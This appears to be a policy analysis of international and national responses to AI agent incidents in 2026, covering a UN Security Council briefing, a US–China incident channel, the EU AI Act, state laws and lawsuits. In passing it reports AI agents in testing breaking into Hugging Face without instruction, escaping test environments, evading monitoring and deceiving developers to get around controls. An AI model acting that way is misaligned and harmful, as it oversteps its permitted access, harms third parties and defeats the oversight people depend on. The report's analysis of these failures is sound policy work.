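The race argument does not fully explain how AI companies behave, because a pure prisoner's dilemma would keep any company from slowing down alone. Altman told the Council that OpenAI had done so before and would do it again, according to Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026), and the company's pauses in August and September support his claim. Anthropic put off training its next model in November while Google kept releasing new ones. These delays lasted weeks, however, and the leading companies are often a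 few months apart. A company can accept losing a few weeks if it keeps most of its position. The race argument is much stronger against the year or two of slower progress that Amodei originally hoped for.

Rivals may also be able to coordinate without a treaty. According to an AFP report in The Korea Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun work on a standards body before the Council met. Shared standards could give each company some of the assurance it needs. But three companies cannot bind the rest, and Open Magazine reports that the same three face an antitrust lawsuit in the United States. A government could solve both problems by making the standards law.

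### Who the Council heard

A former OECD official writing in IPS Journal makes the most detailed criticism of the meeting. Three of the four briefers ran AI companies, and two of them were calling for restraint while building ever more powerful systems. No women and no one from civil society briefed the Council. Only state representatives spoke for the Global South. France could have addressed part of this by inviting Maria Ressa, Bengio's co-chair on the UN Panel.

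The companies were worth inviting because they hold most of the evidence about what their models do, and Altman and Delangue could describe the two sides of the same attack. A warning about a product is also harder to dismiss when it comes from the person selling it. But both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public within months, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Sound The Alarm On AI Risks At UN*, and a claim that a company's product could soon rival a country of geniuses may attract investors as well as worry ambassadors. Delangue also had an interest in telling the Council how an open Chinese model had helped Hugging Face defend itself, because his company's business depends on people sharing models openly.

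Bengio was the only briefer from outside the industry, but he has an interest in which research gets support. A week before the meeting, the governments of Canada and Germany gave 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, his non-profit, which aims to build trustworthy AI. At the meeting, he asked the Council to back technical work on AI that is safe by design. This conflict of interest is much weaker than one created by a share sale, since LawZero does not profit from AI's success.

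The choice of briefers also left out disagreement about the evidence. In 2024 the Council heard Yann LeCun argue that current AI posed no existential risk. In 2026 none of the four briefers argued this, and none came from a Chinese developer. A sceptic might have lost the argument, given what had happened over the summer, but would have given ambassadors a better idea of which claims were in dispute.

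The IPS Journal critic also objects that the briefing ignored AI's effects on society, the economy and work. These include algorithmic discrimination, damage to young people's mental health and online violence against women, which already affect people. The objection is fair about most of what the briefers said, but less fair about the meeting as a whole. Miliband mentioned jobs and protecting children, and Altman warned of upheaval and said that economic gains should serve people.

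The Council's mandate is limited to peace and security, which was part of the trouble. Many members said its work should not encroach on other UN bodies that deal with AI. The critic concludes that "when everyone is in charge, no one is". Amodei's request for a weapons ban fits the mandate well, as does an attack by one country's agents on another's government, but discrimination in hiring does not. A broader meeting might have produced more speeches without bringing agreement any closer. The narrow mandate becomes a serious problem if governments treat the Council's agenda as a list of everything that matters about AI.

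### What came of it

The meeting was a briefing, and the Council adopted no resolution. It created no body to oversee AI, did not define an incident and set no deadline for states to reach an agreement. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, spoke against a global regulatory scheme, so a binding decision was never likely.

The meeting put on public record what the companies say they would accept. Amodei and Altman both asked for common tests, verification and incident reporting, and Bengio wanted a shared definition of incidents as well. The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response and cooperation across borders. Of the briefers' requests, incident reporting had the broadest support and would require companies to give up the least. A government that wants to require it can now quote the companies' statements if they object.

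Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, welcomed the week's calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

Britain has done the most to follow up its speech. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Its four guardrails would be that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check developers' work, and that the public can be confident AI is kept from bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit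 in Miami.

Burnham's guardrails are close to what Amodei and Altman had requested, but they are still aims. They do not specify what a company must do when an expert's check finds a problem, or what happens if the company refuses. The government said in an answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it would give full details of its G20 priorities only after the Miami summit.

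## The United States and China

Britain cannot get common AI principles through the G20 without the United States and China. The United States rejects global governance of AI, while China wants the UN at the centre of it. Neither government is among those whose leaders have jointly called for international rules. Since September 2026 the two have also been negotiating with each other.

### The American case

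The Trump administration opposed global AI governance well before the Hugging Face attack. In February, Michael Kratsios recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He also said at the summit that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

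That same month, the General Assembly approved the 40 members of the UN Panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to the news agency AP. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution founding the Panel pass without a vote.

US official Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September that countries should make their own arrangements for understanding and using AI, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. The reasoning is presumably that nobody can sensibly govern what they do not understand, and even the scientists who build frontier models understand them poorly. A treaty written now might require a test that models can already recognise, and changing the treaty would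 take another round of negotiation. A national agency could drop the test much sooner.

The UN Panel's finding that measurement lags behind capability supports this argument, but it doesn't justify voting against the Panel. Guterres said in February that the Panel would provide "rigorous, independent scientific insight" to all states, whatever their technological capacity. If ignorance is the obstacle, a body that summarises research and makes no recommendations should help. The argument is a better case against detailed international limits on models, though it would also count against detailed national ones.

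Kratsios also thinks each country should set its own AI policy. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions, and to cooperate by sharing best practices. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he told the Council the United States had worked with the leading laboratories to test new capabilities and had set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of security flaws. American representatives would legislate for Americans, he said, and "you should do the same for your people." This approach has some democratic appeal, since voters can remove a legislature but not a UN body.

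When Kratsios made a similar case in 2025, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, replied that regulation remains a matter for sovereign states, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. If so, the UN and the United States disagree less than their speeches suggest. Yoshua Bengio answered more directly, telling the Council that AI is a danger that "none can contain alone", as quoted in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Medicare portal intrusion supports him, because more expertise might have helped Australia detect it, but advice on best practices would not have replaced a prompt warning from abroad.

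Explaining the American vote on the Panel, Lauren Lovelace said the United States would not give authority to international bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". She also complained that the selection of the Panel's members had not been transparent. Ukraine abstained because one of the members is a Russian expert on AI regulation.

A later vote gives Lovelace's worry some support. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, despite Western opposition. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. Much of the text sounds harmless, such as its call to respect human rights throughout an AI system's life and its warning against a monopoly by a few companies and states. But the vote shows that a UN majority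 can pass a text on AI that many democracies reject. The full Assembly was due to consider the resolution in December and could adopt it only as a recommendation.

However, the Panel is a poor example of the danger. Its 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, include two Chinese experts and two Americans. Two seats give China little control over a panel that cannot tell governments what to do. China would have far more control over a bilateral agreement, because it would have to approve every word. Anyone who opposes the Panel for Lovelace's reason should therefore be at least as wary of a deal between Washington and Beijing.

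The last argument is that slowing down would sacrifice the benefits of AI and America's lead. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he would not "stifle growth" of a technology that many people think could become bigger than the Industrial Revolution. The point about benefits is serious, because if AI helps find a treatment for a deadly disease, delaying that treatment by a year means more people die.

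Trump told reporters four days later that the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A lead that large makes it easier to be cautious. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would use up 8% to 12% of that lead, or 12% to 23% if Dario Amodei's lower estimate is right.

Trump could reply that even a short lead will be decisive once AI can build its own successors. That is a reason to oppose a slowdown that China does not join, but a much weaker reason to oppose common tests or incident reports, which need not slow development much and had broader support at the Council.

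### The White House Accord

Six days after the Council meeting, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The Accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported.

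These measures could have helped at OpenAI last summer. An auditor might have noticed that the company was not running its monitoring software on the ExploitGym test, and a board committee might have asked why staff let an earlier test continue after a security alert. But occasional audits would probably not have stopped an attack that lasted three days. Someone also needs the power to make the company fix the problems an auditor finds.

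The Accord's effect depends on why companies keep racing. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a promise with no penalty does not change their incentives. Outside auditors could help a lot if the companies are instead in an assurance game, by showing each one that its rivals are being careful. That would work only if the companies could see one another's audit results.

*AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Amodei had already told the Council that voluntary restraint by the industry was not enough. Their companies' decision to sign the Accord is consistent with this view, since a weak commitment may be better than none. Two months later Amodei proposed a federal law requiring testing and audits, which suggests that he did not think the Accord solved the problem.

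Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the Accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*. An intelligence chief is well placed to learn what foreign laboratories are doing. Publishing the failings of American companies might reassure their competitors, but that job would be less familiar to him.

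Since then, the clearest addition to outside oversight has been the METR team that began working inside Anthropic in October. The team is there because of a promise Amodei made before the Accord existed. Meanwhile, some American states have passed binding AI laws.

### What China wants

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that major powers might use their dominance in AI to pursue "digital hegemony", and that the technology should be "a shared asset for all humanity". He called for more open-source cooperation and said technology companies should submit to public regulation and oversight. CNews reports that he also accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly. He presumably meant the United States.

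China had put forward more formal proposals in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based there, and the government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. The plan covers risk assessment and sharing information about threats, but it also gives a lot of space to computing infrastructure, open-source software and help for developing countries. It treats the UN as the main channel for cooperation.

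This should appeal to a country like Liberia, where a lack of computing power may be a more immediate problem than a rogue agent. It also suits China, because several Chinese companies release open-weight models and the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued new rules limiting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Remote access lets a company rent chips over the internet without importing them. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

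The complaint about monopoly has some merit, even if it is self-interested. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump said in September. But sharing powerful models widely conflicts with controlling them, because developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse of a model once people have downloaded it. The additional open-source cooperation Fu requested would therefore need some limit on which models a company may release.

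China's domestic AI rules cover different matters from its international proposals. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China. They ban content that endangers the state or the socialist system, and require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment. Rules on AI products that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. Abroad, China talks mostly about access, development, emergency cooperation and human control. It does not ask other countries to adopt its rules on political content.

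Lovelace fears that authoritarian governments want to spread a vision of "controlled surveillance societies". The domestic rules make this fear understandable, but the international proposals support it less.

China's 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, which leaves a gap in safeguards against loss of control. A Chinese equivalent of the research model that attacked Hugging Face would fall outside the rules, just as OpenAI's model would have fallen outside the American plan for reviews before launch. A common standard that covered internal models would have to go beyond both the Chinese rules and the American plan.

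### A channel for AI incidents

Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, the day after the Council meeting. The two governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements side by side. The statements are almost identical except for the name of the talks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China calls the AI Dialogue.

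The agreement left most practical questions open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

Experts suggested very different thresholds for using the channel in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents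 this year. If all those organisations had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold could have led to dozens of calls, while Chan's might have led to none.

The channel is meant to stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's agents shut down a Chinese port, and Beijing thinks there is a 40% chance that Washington ordered it. Beijing expects Washington to send a prompt warning 90% of the time after an accident, and to send the same warning as a cover story 30% of the time after a deliberate attack.

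In 100 such cases, 60 would be accidents and 40 would be attacks. The accidents would produce 54 warnings and the attacks would produce 12, so:

- If a warning arrives, the chance of an attack falls from 40% to about 18% (12 out of 66).
- If no warning arrives, the chance rises to about 82% (28 out of 34).

Silence is therefore alarming once both sides expect to hear about accidents. Yet an American government might stay silent because it does not know an accident has happened. Even OpenAI did not recognise its own agents' part in the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended. If Washington learned of accidents so late that it could promptly report only 30% of them, a warning would be just as likely after an attack as after an accident. Neither a warning nor silence would then help Beijing tell the two apart. If Beijing still expected prompt warnings of 90% of accidents, it would treat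 silence after an accident as strong evidence of an attack.

Triolo says that both governments would first need domestic systems that require the major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He also expects the channel to need technical staff. They could send logs with a warning, which would make a false warning harder to pass off as true.

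One precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A closer precedent is their 1971 agreement to notify each other immediately of any accident that could set off a nuclear weapon. These arrangements lowered the risk of a misunderstanding but did not limit either country's weapons. The first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, but the Soviet stockpile still grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

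An AI channel could work the same way while both countries build more powerful models, but it would be harder to run. Soviet and American leaders commanded their own nuclear forces, whereas private companies run most frontier models and may not know what their AI agents are doing.

Even a good communication channel doesn't help if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. CBS News reports that the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

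### What happened in Shenzhen

The two countries agreed in September to hold another exchange in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier suggested the talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

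The leaders met for an hour on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss. In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that the technology always remains under human control. It does not mention guardrails or a separate session of the dialogue. The leaders' conversation may itself have been the promised exchange, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had expected in September.

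Trump described a bigger result the next day, telling reporters, "So, President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails," according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. On the day of the meeting, he had told NBC about minimum guardrails and said that the leaders had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

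The US government also says both leaders believe that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Xi had already agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding seems broader, but without an explanation it is hard to say by how much.

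Trump's change of tone may matter more. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November he said of superintelligence, "Problem is, it may be too super." That remark comes closer to admitting that capability could outrun control than anything Kratsios told the Council. But it is only a remark, and BigGo Finance reports that on the day of the summit Trump also said he would not allow strong regulation to suppress the technology.

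Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that September's limited results could be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. America leads in AI, he said, but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up. A government that expects to overtake its rival has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it behind. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic aim was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

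### Could the two settle it without the UN?

The United States and China have most of the world's computing power for building frontier models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) attributes about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset to the United States and about 15% to China. The dataset covers only part of the world's total, so the combined 90% is a rough estimate. Still, a limit on training that both countries enforced would cover most of the organisations now able to train frontier models.

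Two governments should also find it easier to trust each other than several companies would. In the assurance game described earlier, 90% confidence in each of five rivals was not enough to make caution the better choice. If each government could bind its own companies, it would need to trust only the other government, and 90% confidence would be enough. Reaching that level would depend on verification, which the incident channel does not provide.

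An agreement between the United States and China would be an international guardrail even though no UN body would have to approve it. Trump can therefore reject global governance and still accept the claim that an agreement between states could help. His reference to "joint guardrails" suggests that he does, at least in principle.

An agreement between the United States and China would weaken as other countries caught up. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years. Many more countries could then build one. Finished models are also easy to copy across borders, and an open-weight model released before the agreement would remain available everywhere. Trump has said he will penalise American companies that build data centres abroad. If he succeeds, more of the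 world's computing power would stay where the agreement could cover it, but other countries would have a stronger reason to build their own data centres.

Those countries would also be left out of decisions that affect them. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia about the Medicare portal. If the two governments took over the decisions that Altman does not want to leave to laboratories, Americans would have a say through their elections, but Liberians still would not.

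Talks between the two powers could be combined with wider negotiations, as they were for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a larger negotiating committee in Geneva, and other states secured changes before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. The superpowers needed those states to agree because they would have to forgo nuclear weapons. China's foreign ministry seems to have a similar sequence in mind. Its spokesman called the dialogue with Washington "an important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone, and said the UN should have the central role in global governance.

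Relations between the two governments could also deteriorate before they agree on anything. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the dispute over chips is unresolved. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Even without settling their trade and chip disputes, they could make the incident channel more useful there by agreeing on what counts as an incident and how soon each side must report one.

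## Whether national and regional law is enough

The slow progress between Washington and Beijing supports the argument that governments should use the laws they already have instead of waiting for agreements. AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, made this argument when several dozen leaders called for international rules on AI. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on undisturbed, according to the Swiss financial site cash.ch. He said the European Union (EU) and the US government could act now by enforcing European law and laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He thinks the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

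Spielkamp also thinks politicians are losing control of companies and have mistaken this for losing control of a technology. They could be losing control of both. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being instructed to, and OpenAI's staff had let an earlier test continue after a security alert. Threatening executives with prison cannot give them a safe training method, since nobody has discovered one, but it might persuade them not to train a model without it.

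Domestic law isn't quick either. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Spielkamp's argument still has an advantage, because Europe has already been through that five-year wait.

### The European rules

The AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU. It presumes a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). A company training a model on 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 29 days. The company can argue that its model does not carry systemic risk, and the Commission can add models below the threshold if it finds that they carry that risk.

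Training compute is easy to count, but it becomes a worse guide to what a model can do as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, a company could match today's 3 × 10^25 FLOP model within two years while staying well below the threshold. The Commission would then have to notice the new model and add it individually.

Companies must test systemic-risk models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft. The risks include loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Companies must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

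LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that how much companies must report depends on what counts as a serious incident. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The theft of four private code repositories does not fit easily into any of these categories. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is clearer. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, starting when they learn that the model was involved.

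OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their summer incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Most of OpenAI's delay came earlier, while it failed to recognise its own agents' attack.

Before August, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. In May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access to the company's Mythos model, which Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order companies to correct problems. It can also restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office has 38 more staff and a confidential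 channel for whistleblowers, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company would need a turnover of about €33 billion before its maximum fine reached €1 billion.

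A fine of this size may not be enough to make a company wait. Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion faces a maximum fine of €1.5 billion. If it sees a one in five chance of paying the maximum, the expected fine is €300 million. If delaying a model by six weeks for safety work would lose the company a tenth of its turnover for that period, or about €580 million, the delay would cost more than the expected fine. Losing the European market would be a much bigger threat. If the company earned a quarter of its turnover there, an order that stopped its European sales would cost it about €1 billion a month.

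### What the Commission has done

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Another went to developers of the most advanced models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these requests asked about security, including whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

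OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their summer incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and used its new powers to request more. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

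The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission has not fined either company.

By early December, nearly five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it more than doubled in that time. Spielkamp's expectation that enforcement would end the problem quickly looks optimistic, even for the regulator with the strongest powers. Investigations need time to be fair, though, and companies may behave better merely because they expect one.

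Some campaigners for stricter enforcement share this concern. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three European organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the Commission to use fines and removal from the market if necessary. They complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. They also ask the EU to support a new international body, so they evidently don't think that enforcing existing law makes an international agreement unnecessary.

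### Models still in testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, so lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," the Irish lawyer Barry Scannell told Euronews, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The competition lawyer Stijn Huijts mostly agrees, and argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that internal research models and tests before release generally fall outside the Act.

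The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. An official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission thinks the Act covers the July attack because Hugging Face has European customers.

The Commission has a better argument than the comparison with a virus. One of the tested models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, and an exemption for testing before release does not obviously cover a product that customers are using. The Act also requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from development, and Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to do this. Scannell's interpretation seems stronger for the research model, which OpenAI never meant to sell.

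Even if the Commission wins, it will be able to punish escapes but not supervise the tests that lead to them. When OpenAI's staff decided on 27 June to let a test continue, no European official could have stopped it under the Commission's own interpretation. The Act would also do little about the danger that worries Dario Amodei most, a company using an unreleased model to build more capable successors, because this could go on for months without anything escaping or reaching the European market.

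The exemption shows that existing law is not enough, but the EU could close this gap by amending its own law, without an international agreement.

### Three American states

American states regulate frontier developers more lightly, but California's law reaches further into the laboratory:

- **California:** SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A violation can cost up to $1 million.
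- **New York:** The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires published safety plans, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.
- **Illinois:** SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028.

California's reporting duty is narrow. Most of its incident categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could plausibly argue that the Hugging Face attack was not a reportable incident under this law.

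The first Illinois audits are at least 13 months away. Even at the slower of the UN Panel's two rates, the length of task that models can complete would more than triple in that time. In September, legislators behind the laws in all three states jointly urged companies to slow down (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). Their appeal suggests they did not expect their own laws to cause a slowdown.

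### Hacking laws and lawsuits

The weakest part of Spielkamp's case is his threat of prison, which depends on hacking law. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that such law assumes a human intended the break-in. The EU's directive on attacks against information systems also covers intentional acts.

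Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a company could be liable for recklessness if it disabled a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to an outside network. But the relevant clause applies to someone who intentionally gains unauthorised access and then recklessly causes damage, so prosecutors would still have to find a person who intended the break-in. OpenAI's agents arguably intended it, but they can't be put on trial. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel told Congress the bureau should pursue people who create such models to commit crimes.

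Civil lawsuits look more promising because they need not depend on criminal intent. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance (harm to a community or a considerable number of people). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

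Neither claim depends on whether OpenAI had put a model on the market. When Bonta subpoenaed the company in October, he said developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks "during model testing and development" as well as afterwards (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). Old, general laws may therefore cover a test that Europe's AI-specific law does not.

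The penalties would be small for OpenAI. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total. A court could count differently, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The more important request is for an order that changes how the company works. Florida's attorney general has asked for an order stopping OpenAI's frontier work unless outsiders oversee it.

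A court order binds only the company in the case. If OpenAI has to slow down while its competitors don't, less careful companies could benefit. A law from Congress would avoid this, at least among American developers.

Other plaintiffs may struggle to get that far. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI under California's hacking law in September, after Hugging Face indicated it would not sue. The group does not claim that agents hacked it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). It is suing through the state's unfair competition law, under which private plaintiffs normally must show they lost money or property. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

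Legislators could make liability stricter. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared an AI developer to somebody who owns a tiger and does not lock the cage. Under the common law, the tiger's owner is usually liable even if he did lock it. Applying the same rule to AI would spare victims from proving that a developer was careless, which is hard when the developer holds the evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would move toward this rule by treating frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes that developers document their safety work, because secrecy makes it hard to establish who is responsible. Any legislature could adopt either idea without an international agreement.

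### How one market's rules spread

The laws of a large market can affect companies based elsewhere. A company that wants European customers must follow European rules for what it sells them. It may then follow the same rules everywhere, because running two versions of a product can cost more than obeying the stricter law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect.

One region's law can make frontier models safer elsewhere, because training a separate model for that region would be extremely expensive. If European law makes a company fix a dangerous ability before release, customers in Brazil benefit too. But a company can easily release a model in some countries and not in others, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new Llama model from the EU because of EU regulations.

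The Brussels effect therefore depends on how much a rule costs companies. Suppose a company makes €5 billion a year in profit from Europe. It would pay €500 million for tests and audits to keep that business. But if a European rule delayed all of its models by six months, and it expected to lose €10 billion worldwide to faster rivals, it would do better to leave. The Brussels effect can spread testing and incident reporting but is unlikely to slow development outside Europe. Governments could raise the cost of leaving by combining their markets, as *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) recommends.

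### Foreign developers and changing laws

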